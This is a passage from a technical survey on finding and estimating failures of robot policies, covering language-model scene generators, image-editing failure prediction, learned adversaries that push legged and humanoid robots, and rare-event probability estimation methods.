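*ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from something the robot does, such as turning on a tap, and uses a language model to suggest why it might do that, such as to water a plant, rinse a dish or thaw frozen vegetables. The model adds the objects that each reason requires, and a constraint solver places them. Ten robot behaviours with five variants each yielded 38 working scenes. Most of the others failed because the reason needed a moving part that the object lacked, such as a shelf that had to open. Even the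 working scenes are less realistic than their descriptions suggest, because the simulator does not model temperature and the vegetables never thaw.

| System | Starts from | How it catches invalid scenes | Seeks failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneSmith | Written description | Critic agent, removal of overlaps, settling under gravity | No |
| RoboLab | Theme and object catalogue | Geometric solver, settling, error messages to the model | No |
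| EmbodiedStudio | Task request | Simulator runs, separate reviewer | No |
| SimFoundry | Video of a real scene | Removal of overlaps in a simulator | No |
| ReGen | Something the robot does | Plausibility check by a language model, constraint solver | Only in driving |

For robot arms, all five systems only add variety. Running a policy in their scenes is random sampling, with a language model in place of the random number generator. ReGen does search for dangerous cases, but in a driving simulator. Its scenarios there led to collisions in 77 to 96% of runs, depending on which of four traffic situations was tested. ChatScene, an earlier language-model method, reached 70 to 95% in the same situations. ReGen was clearly ahead in only one, obstacles met while turning, where its collision rate was 83% and ChatScene's was 70%.

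A tester could combine a scene generator with the feedback loop of Karnik and colleagues by putting the scenes in which the robot failed into the next prompt. The policy would have to be good enough for its failures to be informative. In SceneSmith's trial, a simple pick-and-place program succeeded in 16 of 100 scenes and a deliberately worsened version in 12. Pfaff and colleagues take this as evidence that their pipeline can be used to tell good policies from bad ones, but chance could easily produce a gap of four scenes.

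### Editing what the robot sees

All these scenes exist only in simulators, and building an accurate simulator for a new robot and room can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid the simulator by editing photographs. Their system, RoboART, predicts how much a given change will lower a policy's success rate without running the robot under that change.

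Majumdar and colleagues trained two diffusion policies to grasp objects with a real robot arm, using more than 3,000 demonstrations, all under the same light and on the same pink mat. One was a plain diffusion policy, and the other was a hybrid that left the large movements to a motion planner. Each succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. The researchers then chose twelve changes: red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue table; a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle among the objects; a person standing close by; and a different table height.

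For each change, RoboART takes photographs from the start of ordinary attempts and gives them to the image model Imagen 3 with an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". Imagen 3 returns four versions of each photograph. A vision-language model compares them with the original and chooses the best one, or discards all four if none shows the right change. This yields 100 edited photographs per change.

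The next step measures how unusual each edited photograph is for the policy itself. Partway through its network, the policy turns what it observes into a long list of numbers, called an embedding and written $\phi(o)$ for an observation $o$. RoboART compares this with the embeddings of ordinary training photographs $o'$:

$$s(o) = \text{average of } 1 - \cos\big(\phi(o), \phi(o')\big) \text{ over the } k \text{ most similar } o'.$$

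The score is near zero if the policy has seen something very similar and grows as the picture becomes less familiar. A picture counts as anomalous if its score exceeds a threshold. RoboART sets this threshold so that the share of ordinary pictures above it equals the policy's failure rate under ordinary conditions. The predicted success rate under a change is then the share of edited pictures that are not anomalous.

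For example, suppose a policy has a success rate of 65% and is tested with 100 ordinary photographs that it didn't train on. The threshold is the 66th-lowest score, so about 35 photographs score above it. If 90 of the 100 photographs with an edited table height score above it, the predicted success rate is 10%.

These predictions can be wrong, because the threshold makes the two rates match only under ordinary conditions, and a picture can be unfamiliar without making the arm miss. To check the predictions, Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials on the real robot, at least 20 per policy for each change. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person near the table made almost no difference. RoboART had correctly predicted that table height would matter far more. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because the training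 data included objects in many positions on the table but no one standing that close to it.

Over all twelve changes, the average gap between predicted and measured success rates was 0.10 for the hybrid policy and 0.19 for the plain one. Majumdar and colleagues describe both as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That seems right for 0.10 but generous for 0.19, because with 20 trials and a true success rate of 50%, even a perfect prediction would miss the measured rate by about 0.09 on average.

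They also ran the detector on real photographs of the changed scenes. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited photographs. This suggests that most of the error doesn't come from unrealistic editing, but the predictions from real photographs are noisier because there were only about 20 per change.

The predictions can also guide data collection. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 new demonstrations, roughly an hour's work, for each of the three changes that RoboART had predicted to be worst for the hybrid policy: blue light, a blue table and the different table height. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often under these changes. It also succeeded two to five times as often under the other colours of light and table, which the new data didn't include. The researchers didn't train a comparison policy on the same amount of data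 from randomly chosen changes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from using RoboART's predictions to choose the three.

RoboART edits only the first picture of each attempt, before the arm has touched anything, so it can't show a mug slipping out of the gripper, a lid that sticks or a can that is full instead of empty. A heavier object that looks the same gets the same prediction. In the edited pictures, changing the light doesn't change the shadows, and because Imagen 3 edits each camera's picture separately, the bin in the overhead view may not match the bin in the wrist view. The output is a single number, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the arm would stop short of the object or hit the person standing beside it.

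### The generator's idea of an unusual kitchen

A language model learns about kitchens largely from what people write, and people write about what they find worth mentioning, such as burnt pans and spilled milk. Few people would mention a charging cable across the counter or a tea towel over the drawer handle, although either could cause a robot arm to fail. A generator may therefore produce dramatic scenes too often and leave out dull ones that are common in real homes.

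Only indirect measurements of this bias exist. Srikanth and colleagues sorted the instructions from each method into their eight styles. On LIBERO, the plain rephrasings covered 36% of the styles, ERT's instructions covered 33%, and Q-DIG's covered 97%. GPT-4o wrote all of them, so it could write in nearly every style but used only about three of the eight unless the program asked for a particular one. The comparison favours Q-DIG, which aimed for those eight styles, but it shows how narrow a model's default output can be.

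Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the descriptions of driving scenes differed in meaning. ReGen scored 0.23, and plain prompting of GPT-4o scored 0.15 to 0.18, depending on the settings. On another measure, which compares only the words, plain prompting with more randomness scored slightly higher than ReGen, at 0.78 against 0.74. A set of wildly unrealistic scenes would score well on both, because neither measures whether the scenes resemble real ones, which a tester also needs to know.

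In a study by Pfaff and colleagues, 205 participants judged SceneSmith's rooms more realistic than those of other generators in 92% of comparisons. But most of the other rooms were sparsely furnished, and none were real homes. People may also judge a room realistic because it looks typical, so their judgments may not help find scenes that are unusual but real. For RoboLab, GPT-4.1 chose scenes generated by GPT-4o over a simple grid layout in 82% of cases. Two models from the same company may well be wrong about what a messy counter looks like in the same way. None of these papers compares its scenes with a survey of real homes, so the size of the bias is unknown.

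For falsification, bias in the generated scenes means only that some failures stay hidden. A failure in a valid and feasible scene is a real weakness, whatever the source of the scene. But because of the bias, the failure rate in generated scenes can't be treated as the rate in a real home kitchen.

Starting from real material reduces the bias. SimFoundry's twins copy an actual tabletop, so the original clutter is real, although models still determine how the cousins differ from it. Another remedy is to tell the generator what to vary, as Q-DIG does with eight styles and RoboART with twelve changes. But people wrote both lists, so the lists omit anything their writers forgot, just as the catalogues omitted mirrors. Checks by a second model may make the bias worse. ReGen drops a proposed cause if the language model rates it implausible, and a model whose training data rarely mentions charging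 cables on kitchen counters might remove the cable as a mistake.

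## Disturbance search against legged and humanoid controllers

Scene generators set up the room before the robot moves, but a walking robot can also fail because of something that happens during the rollout, such as a push, a slip or a wrong sensor reading. These failures are in some ways easier to search for than those of a robot arm. Recognising a fall doesn't require a language model. *ADP* (2026), for example, counts a fall when the torso touches the ground, the robot's base drops below 30 cm or the body leans by more than about 53°. Simulation is also much faster, because most of these controllers don't use camera images. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

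The main difficulty in disturbance search is the number of scenario parameters. A push with forward and sideways components, specified 50 times a second for 20 seconds, takes 2,000 numbers to describe. That is too many for Bayesian optimisation, and CMA-ES would need very many rollouts.

The usual solution is to train a second policy, the adversary. At each time step, it observes the robot's state and chooses a disturbance within fixed limits, such as a push, a sensor error or a command to turn left. It learns by reinforcement learning, as the walking policy did, but its reward rises as the robot comes closer to falling. It can, for instance, time a push for when one foot is in the air. Adaptive stress testing can use the same technique.

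### What random disturbances miss

Most walking policies are already trained with random pushes, masses and friction, which is called domain randomisation. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) changes the mass of a humanoid's trunk by −2 to +5 kg and shifts its centre of mass by up to 10 cm along each axis. *ReLoco* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk and to get up again, changes the robot's forward speed by up to 5 m/s every 15 to 20 seconds, which can knock it over.

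These random pushes are strong, but they don't depend on what the robot is doing. Suppose a robot falls only if eight small pushes in a row each come within 45° of the worst direction at that moment. A random push does so one time in four, so a random sequence of eight would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts. An adversary that has learned the right directions could succeed on its first attempt. Stronger random pushes wouldn't solve this, because a policy can learn to survive a hard push without learning to resist a series of small, well-timed ones.

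Randomisation is also difficult to tune. Long and colleagues found that strong forces early in training can ruin it, while the robot learns little from forces that are too weak later on. Many developers therefore raise the force gradually. *FALCON* (2025) does this with the forces on a humanoid's hands, and the resulting robots pull carts and open doors. *Heracles* (2026) reports that controllers that follow a reference motion recover only from the kinds of disturbance included in randomisation, often by stiffening the whole body instead of stepping as a person would.

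### The origins of the learned adversary

Developers first used learned adversaries to train robots, not to test them. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, started from the idea that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is the same as a force pulling back on the foot. A policy that withstands every force within some limit should therefore also withstand many errors in the simulator. The walker $\mu$ and the adversary $\nu$ play a game over the same reward $r$:

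$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t^{\mu}, a_t^{\nu})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a_t^{\mu}$ and $a_t^{\nu}$ are the two actions. This is a zero-sum game, because whatever the walker gains the adversary loses. The program trains one of them while the other stays fixed, then swaps, and repeats this until neither improves. On simple simulated bodies, the resulting policies earned more reward than ordinary ones even with no adversary present. Pinto and colleagues warn, however, that an adversary with too much force can stop the robot from ever learning its task.

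H-infinity control, an older branch of control theory, handles the problem of force limits by bounding the ratio of the robot's error to the size of the disturbance, so a small push may cause only a small error. Long and colleagues train four-legged robots with this bound. Their adversary's reward is the error it causes minus $\eta$ times the size of its force, where $\eta$ is the largest ratio the designer will accept. A light push that makes the robot stumble can therefore receive a higher reward than a hard shove that causes slightly more error. The robot has to keep the ratio below $\eta$ on average.

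A policy trained against an adversary but without the bound failed immediately on every terrain, even under ordinary random forces. Long and colleagues then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The policies trained by other methods failed in their first test against their new adversaries, while the one trained with both the adversary and the bound withstood repeated attacks. The researchers also trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs, which is closer to the humanoid case. Under sudden forces of 100 to 150 N, it fell less often than one trained with random forces.

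### Toppling a robot with small pushes

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the adversary mainly for testing. They attacked two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple policy that walks without seeing the ground. The other had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in real underground environments.

Against the simple policy, the adversary could push the body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. On a 50 kg robot, such a push changes the speed by only 0.04 m/s in one time step. The adversary's training maximises

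$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta_i\|_\infty .$$

The term $-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}}$ costs the adversary one point for every step in which the robot has not failed, and $\gamma$ makes later steps count slightly less. The auxiliary reward gives credit for partial progress:

$$r_t^{\text{aux}} = 0.1\,g_z + 0.05\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + 5\sum_j \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\Big).$$

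Here $g_z$ is −1 when the robot stands upright and 1 when it has turned over, and $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ measure how fast the body is rocking. The last term counts joints whose torque $\tau_j$ exceeds a soft limit. The weights shown are for causing falls. While the robot stands still and upright, the adversary gets −1.1 per step. If the robot leans by 30°, rocks at 2 radians a second and has one joint 10% over its limit, the adversary gets about −0.39. Like a robustness score, the auxiliary reward therefore measures how close the robot is to failure.

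The last term of the first formula makes the attack smooth. The norm $\|\theta_i\|_\infty$ measures the size of the weights in layer $i$ of the adversary's network, and the product over all layers limits how fast the output can change with the input. If three layers have sizes of 2, 3 and 1.5, a one-unit change in the input can change the output by at most 9. Without this term, the adversary jumped back and forth between its largest positive and negative values, which real disturbances rarely do.

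Shi and colleagues also tried the zero-sum reward and removed parts of their own reward one at a time:

| Adversary's reward | Training rounds to converge | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the walker's reward | 320 | No |
| No cost for steps without a failure | 280 | No |
| No credit for leaning and rocking | 650 | Yes |
| No credit for high torque | 720 | Yes |

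Negating the walker's reward failed because the walker could score lower by staying up than by falling. Its reward includes terms for keeping to the commanded speed and using little torque, among others, while a fall gives 0. Suppose a staggering robot loses 0.5 points per step. The zero-sum adversary then gains 0.5 per step until the robot falls and nothing afterward, so it learns to keep the robot staggering.

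Shi and colleagues also ran four standard push tests with the same force limits as the learned adversary: a constant push in a random direction, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and single impacts of 0.2 seconds. None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time. A tester who ran only the standard tests could have correctly concluded that such pushes topple the robot in fewer than 0.3% of trials, but would have learned nothing about the worst case.

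The simple policy was easy to defeat because it was trained without random pushes. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a similar policy with random forces of up to 100 N. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy without this training, but a learned adversary with the same 100 N limit still made the robot fall.

### Attacking the competition policy

The policy from the Subterranean Challenge rarely fails in the real world. The adversary could change its commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s and its turning rate by up to 0.5 radians a second, add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push on the feet with up to 15 N, roughly the weight of 1.5 kg. No value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per time step.

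Within these limits, no single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but every combination of two did, as did all three together, so testing one type at a time would have missed these failures. On stairs in simulation, the adversary also used the surroundings, turning the robot towards the edge of a step before making it fall.

Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on the real robot using only commands and orientation errors, since nobody can reproduce an exact sequence of forces on hardware. With orientation errors of up to 2°, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality. With errors of up to 3°, it lost its balance in both, although an emergency stop kept the real robot from hitting the ground. Two error levels on a flat floor make a coarse comparison, but the attack probably didn't rely on a quirk of the simulator, since it also worked on the real robot.

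The size of the error is realistic too. Motion capture showed that the real robot's orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3° during ordinary indoor walking. But the attack needs errors of that size in the right order, together with the right commands, and the experiments don't show how often this would happen by chance.

### Repairing the policy and attacking it again

Shi and colleagues then continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5% probability of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this probability low because a robot that faces the adversary too often becomes over-cautious. Afterwards, a newly trained adversary could not make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it by hand. The retraining hardly affected ordinary walking, as the average error in following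 commands changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains.

An experiment with the simple policy shows why the second attack is necessary. Shi and colleagues first let the adversary push sideways in only one direction and retrained the policy on those attacks. A new adversary that could push both ways made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first had not used.

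The same procedure can also measure a robot's robustness. The tester lowers the adversary's force limit until the robot no longer falls, and the score is the lowest limit at which the adversary could still make it fall. By this measure, training with random pushes improved robustness, and further training against an adversary improved it more. The score can overstate robustness, however, because a poorly trained adversary needs more force than a good one to make the robot fall.

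### Selective attacks on a humanoid

Learned adversaries against humanoids still seem to be rare. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains one against a Unitree G1. The adversary falsifies the robot's sensor readings and alters its joint movements and torques, rather than pushing it. If it did this at every step, the robot would learn to move timidly everywhere, because conditions would always be bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the adversary also decide at each step whether to attack, and they penalize it by $\lambda$ when it does.

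The adversary learned not to disturb the robot on flat ground and to attack when the robot started to climb stairs. The best value for the penalty in one set of tests was 0.1, and much higher values made the attacks too rare for the robot to learn anything from them.

The success rates in simulation were:

| Training | Random disturbances | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
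| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A test with random disturbances would make the last two policies look nearly equal, while the learned attack separates them completely. The 95.7% may be too favourable because the policy may have been trained against the same attacks used in the test. Long and colleagues trained a new adversary against their finished policy, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains ten new adversaries from different random starting points against each policy.

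Zhang and colleagues tested two controllers on the real G1, with 20 trials each on five terrains. The controller trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 55% of trials on slopes and 45% on stairs, compared with 90% and 85% for the one trained against the adversary. Over all five terrains, success rose from 64% to 90%. The difference on grass, 16 successes against 19, could be chance, but the overall difference is too large for that. The trials tested rough ground rather than attacks, so they show that adversarial training helped with difficulties the adversary had not chosen. In a separate test with a 48-second dance, the controller trained with domain randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished.

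*HWC-Loco* (Lin, Qiao et al., 2025) avoids timid movement in another way. It trains one policy to walk as commanded and another to recover in extreme conditions, and a third network selects which one controls the robot, so only the recovery policy has to be trained for the worst case.

### Humanoids that carry things

Recent work on humanoids that carry or handle objects mostly tests them with fixed or random forces. *SteadyTray* (2026) pushes either a simulated humanoid or the object on its tray, in many directions and at many strengths. The robot succeeded in 74.4% of trials when the push hit the robot and 73.9% when it hit the object. *I-BFM* (2026) presses down on a carried box with 200 N for 0.2 seconds. *Into My Arms* (2026) trains a simulated agent to carry balls and people, with a 10% chance at each time step that a force of 300 to 500 N hits the ball or the person's chest. With these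 forces, the agent learned to hold the ball differently, with one hand underneath and the other around it.

Posture can greatly affect how well a humanoid withstands a push. In *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026), a humanoid fell in 51% of trials when pushed while crouching. A version trained without target positions for the hands or forces on them fell in 96%. Restoring only the target positions raised success to 16.7%, compared with 48.9% for the full method, so training with forces accounted for most of the gain.

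As with robot arms, a search adds little while simple tests still cause many failures. If a humanoid falls in half of all push tests, its engineers already have plenty of failures to fix. A learned adversary will become useful once the robot passes those tests.

Other recent controllers estimate the disturbance and react to it. *ADAPT* (2026) gives a humanoid's policy an estimate of the outside forces on its joints. With the estimate, the robot drifted less when pushed. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) reports that its adaptive controller beat domain randomisation in every test environment, and by a larger margin when disturbances were present. An adversary would be a good test of both controllers, because a series of pushes that makes the estimate wrong may cause the policy to fail.

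### Limits of the method

The result depends heavily on the limits people set on the adversary. Shi and colleagues chose theirs from experience with robots in the field. One degree of orientation error made the difference between their robot staying up and falling, so an expert who set a slightly tighter limit would have reported that the robot was safe. Limits for a four-legged robot in a cave also don't carry over to a humanoid in a kitchen, where a child may hang on its arm. Even if the limits keep every push ordinary, the whole series may be one that would almost never occur.

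Each training run also tends to find only one way to make the robot fail. Shi and colleagues found other failures, including a leg hitting the body and an overloaded knee motor, by changing the reward weights, but they had to decide in advance which kinds to look for. If an adversary finds no failures, the robot may be robust or the adversary's training may have gone badly.

Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for much simpler systems in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*. Over $T$ steps, their disturbance generator falls behind the best one in a large class by a total that grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per step is therefore about ten times smaller over 100 times as many steps. The proof needs a linear system, in which doubling every input doubles the response. A walking robot is not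 linear, because its feet keep hitting and leaving the ground.

The largest gap is in testing robots that work near people and furniture. Nearly all the attacks described here took place on open ground or stairs, with nobody nearby, and the oracle counted every fall alike. In a home, falling onto a toddler is much worse than falling onto a carpet. A robot can also hurt someone while avoiding a fall, for example by stepping back onto a person's foot or flinging out an arm that holds a hot pan. An oracle that checks only for falls will count these cases as successes.

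Existing work covers parts of this problem. *SafeFall* (2025) taught a humanoid to fall more gently, for instance by bracing with its elbows, which roughly halved the peak forces on its joints and at the points of contact. But it is designed to protect the robot, and protecting a person underneath might require a different fall. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) tested programs that change a humanoid's movements to avoid collisions. With five obstacles around the robot, four of the five programs compared avoided every collision, but with 30 obstacles, all five had collisions, lasting between 96 and 646 time steps in total. This was a small study of one simulated task with stationary obstacles, and it used preset levels of crowding, sensor noise and delay instead of a search. An adversary could be rewarded for making the robot fall towards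 a person or hit one while recovering, but such tests seem to be missing so far.

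## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A learned adversary can show that some series of pushes makes a humanoid fall, but not how often this will happen. That depends on the failure probability, $P = \int \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,p(x)\,dx$, where $p$ is the nominal distribution of scenarios and $\mathbf{1}_F(x)$ is 1 if the rollout in scenario $x$ fails and 0 otherwise. The methods for estimating $P$ all take $p$ as given.

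### What plain sampling costs

The obvious method is to draw $N$ scenarios from $p$, run them and divide the number of failures by $N$. Each rollout is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance $P(1-P)$, so the estimate has variance $P(1-P)/N$. Its relative error $\delta$, the standard deviation divided by $P$, is

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{1}{P\,\delta^2}.$$

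Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes a million random rollouts, of which about 100 will fail. About one estimate in three will still be off by more than 10%.

The table converts this into time, assuming 20 seconds per rollout on a single simulator, as in VLATest, and one minute per attempt, including resetting the scene, on a real arm that works day and night. The last column assumes 4,096 simulated walking robots running at once, the same number Long and colleagues used, each doing a 20-second rollout in real time.

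| Failure probability | Rollouts for 10% error | One simulator | One real arm | 4,096 simulated walkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 4,900 | 27 hours | 3.4 days | under a minute |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 231 days | 1.9 years | 82 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 63 years | 190 years | 5.7 days |

The best VLAs still fail in a few percent of LIBERO rollouts, so plain sampling is good enough to estimate their failure rates in simulation. Faster methods matter when failures are much rarer or the rollouts must run on hardware.

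A tester who only wants an upper limit needs fewer rollouts. If $N$ rollouts all succeed, the failure probability is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rollouts without a failure. Testers rarely run that many trials on a real robot. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026) reports that a real Unitree G1 performed 177 motion clips without falling, which gives a lower limit of 98% on its success rate. However, the clips had first passed a check in simulation, so the limit doesn't apply to motions that the check would have rejected.

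Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation* that the accuracy of plain sampling doesn't depend on the number of scenario parameters or the shape of the failure region. The faster methods all give up some of this reliability.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling wastes almost every rollout on a success. Importance sampling draws the scenarios from another distribution $q$, the proposal, under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the integral unchanged:

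$$P = \int \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx, \qquad \hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_F(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The weight $w$ corrects for the choice of $q$. If the proposal makes a scene 100 times as common as it is in ordinary use, each failure in that scene counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur under $p$. Its variance is

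$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}_F\,w^2\big] - P^2\Big),$$

so a good proposal keeps the weights of the failures small and nearly equal. The ideal proposal is $q^*(x) = \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,p(x)/P$, which draws only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur. Every weight then equals $P$, and a single rollout gives the exact answer. Unfortunately, writing down $q^*$ requires knowing $P$, but it shows what to aim for.

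A diffusion policy can fail in a scene on some runs and succeed on others, so the best proposal is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the chance of failure in scene $x$. For example, if two scenes are equally common, but the policy always fails in the first and fails 1% of the time in the second, the best proposal samples the second a tenth as often as the first.

A one-dimensional example shows the savings. Suppose a single disturbance $u$ follows the standard normal distribution and the robot fails when $u > 4$. The true failure probability is 0.0000317, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws for a 10% error. Now let the proposal be a normal distribution centred at 4, with the same width. The weight becomes

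$$w(u) = \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{e^{-(u-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4u}.$$

Suppose six draws are 2.9, 3.6, 4.1, 4.4, 4.9 and 5.6. The first two are not failures, so they count as zero. The other four have weights of about 0.000225, 0.000068, 0.000009 and 0.0000006. Their sum divided by six is about 0.00005, which is the right order of magnitude. The average of $\mathbf{1}_F w^2$ under the proposal is $e^{16}$ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or about $5.5\,P^2$. The relative variance per draw is therefore about 4.5, and reaching a 10% error takes about $4.5/0.01 = 450$ draws, roughly 7,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

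### The collapse in many dimensions

A robot's scenario has many parameters, most of which hardly affect a given failure. Ideally, the proposal would leave these unchanged, but a program has to estimate the proposal's centre from a few failures, and random variation among those failures shifts the irrelevant parameters too.

Shifting one standard normal parameter by $s$ standard deviations multiplies the average of $w^2$ by $e^{s^2}$. If the program estimates the centre from four failures, the typical error is half a standard deviation per parameter. With 25 irrelevant parameters, the factor is $e^{25 \times 0.25} = e^{6.25}$, or about 500, and the number of draws needed rises from 450 to about 285,000. With 100 irrelevant parameters, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, and plain sampling would be far better.

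The estimate also tends to be too low. With the 25 shifted parameters, the median draw has a weight about 23 times smaller than it should be. The average is correct only because a few very rare draws have enormous weights, and a test of ordinary length will probably contain none of them.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) includes a test problem with 40 parameters and four equally likely failure regions. A proposal made of eight Gaussians with unrestricted covariance matrices underestimated the failure probability by 99.7% on average. Missing three of the four regions would have lowered the estimate by only 75%, so collapsed weights must account for most of the error.

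They addressed this by letting each Gaussian stretch freely in only eight learned directions, with a single width in all the others, which reduced the average error to 2.4%. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020) goes further and changes the distribution only along the directions that affect failure. But finding those directions requires gradients, which a black-box robot simulator doesn't provide.

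### Cross-entropy estimation

The cross-entropy method, which moves a Gaussian towards the worst scenes found so far, can also build the proposal automatically. As an estimator, it keeps the weights, so that the Gaussian approaches the ideal proposal $q^*$ instead of merely reaching some failure. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe one round:

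1. Draw scenarios from the current proposal, run them and record their weights.
2. Sort them by how close they came to failure, and set a temporary threshold that the worst tenth, for example, exceed. The threshold never goes beyond the real definition of failure.
3. Fit the new proposal to the scenarios beyond the threshold, counting each one by its weight.

In the one-dimensional example, the first proposal is the nominal distribution itself. The worst tenth of its draws lie above 1.28 and average about 1.75, which becomes the centre of the next proposal. The worst tenth of the next draws lie above 3.04, and their weighted average is 3.32. In the third round, more than a tenth of the draws exceed 4, so the program uses 4, the real failure threshold, and the centre moves to 4.23. The program can then estimate $P$ with this nearly ideal proposal, which it found with a few thousand draws and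 no prior information about where the failures were.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids weights altogether. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, each of which is easy to estimate. For the same example, with thresholds at which a tenth of the remaining draws survive, the product is

$$P(u>4) = \underbrace{P(u>1.28)}_{0.1}\;\underbrace{P(u>2.33 \mid u>1.28)}_{0.1}\;\underbrace{P(u>3.09 \mid u>2.33)}_{0.1}\;\underbrace{P(u>3.72 \mid u>3.09)}_{0.1}\;\underbrace{P(u>4 \mid u>3.72)}_{0.32} \approx 0.000032.$$

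The program estimates the first factor by plain sampling. Each later factor requires new scenarios beyond the previous threshold, which the program makes by slightly changing the survivors. It accepts each changed parameter with a probability that depends on how common the new value is under $p$. It then runs the new scenario and keeps it if it is beyond the threshold. Otherwise, it counts the old scenario again.

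According to Beck and Zuev's formula, subset simulation needs about 800 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling when the failure probability is 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000, it needs about 17 times fewer, which would cut the 231 days on one simulator to about two weeks. That is still much slower than importance sampling with a good proposal, but subset simulation works much better when there are many parameters.

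For a walking robot, the program can instead copy the simulation when a rollout passes a threshold, such as a 20° lean of the body, and continue each copy with new random pushes. This variant, called splitting, avoids rerunning the first part of the rollout. But all copies share the original's friction and masses, so splitting alone can't account for uncertainty about those values.

Both variants need a score that gives some warning before failure. A humanoid usually leans before it falls, but a VLA that misreads an instruction may go straight from picking up the right object to picking up the wrong one, with no intermediate stage at which to set a threshold.

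### Proposals that depend on the state

In a long task, a fixed proposal has to specify every disturbance in advance. As in adversarial testing, the solution is a network that chooses each disturbance from the current state. For estimation, the network has to output a probability distribution $q(x_t \mid s_t)$ over disturbances so that the program can compute weights:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

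The simulator's randomness and the policy's random choices have the same probabilities under both distributions, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. If the network doubles the probability of each of ten pushes that lead to a fall, that fall counts as $0.5^{10}$, about a thousandth of a fall.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains such a network. The method keeps a set of rollouts and repeatedly draws possible replacements from the network. It accepts or rejects each one so that the set comes to resemble the true distribution of failures, then fits the network to the set. Because the set may contain no failures at first, the method also gives some weight to near misses. For an F-16 that has to pull out of a dive, the network learned to add errors to the measured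 roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up, which delays the manoeuvre.

The table compares results on simple test systems. The error column gives the average error and the spread across repeated runs. The last column is the relative error plain sampling would have with the same number of rollouts, calculated from the formula above.

| Test system | True failure probability | Method | Rollouts | Error | Plain sampling |
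|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | Cross-entropy, ignores the state | 50,000 | −54% ± 5% | ±101% |
| Pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | State-dependent | 50,000 | −4% ± 6% | ±101% |
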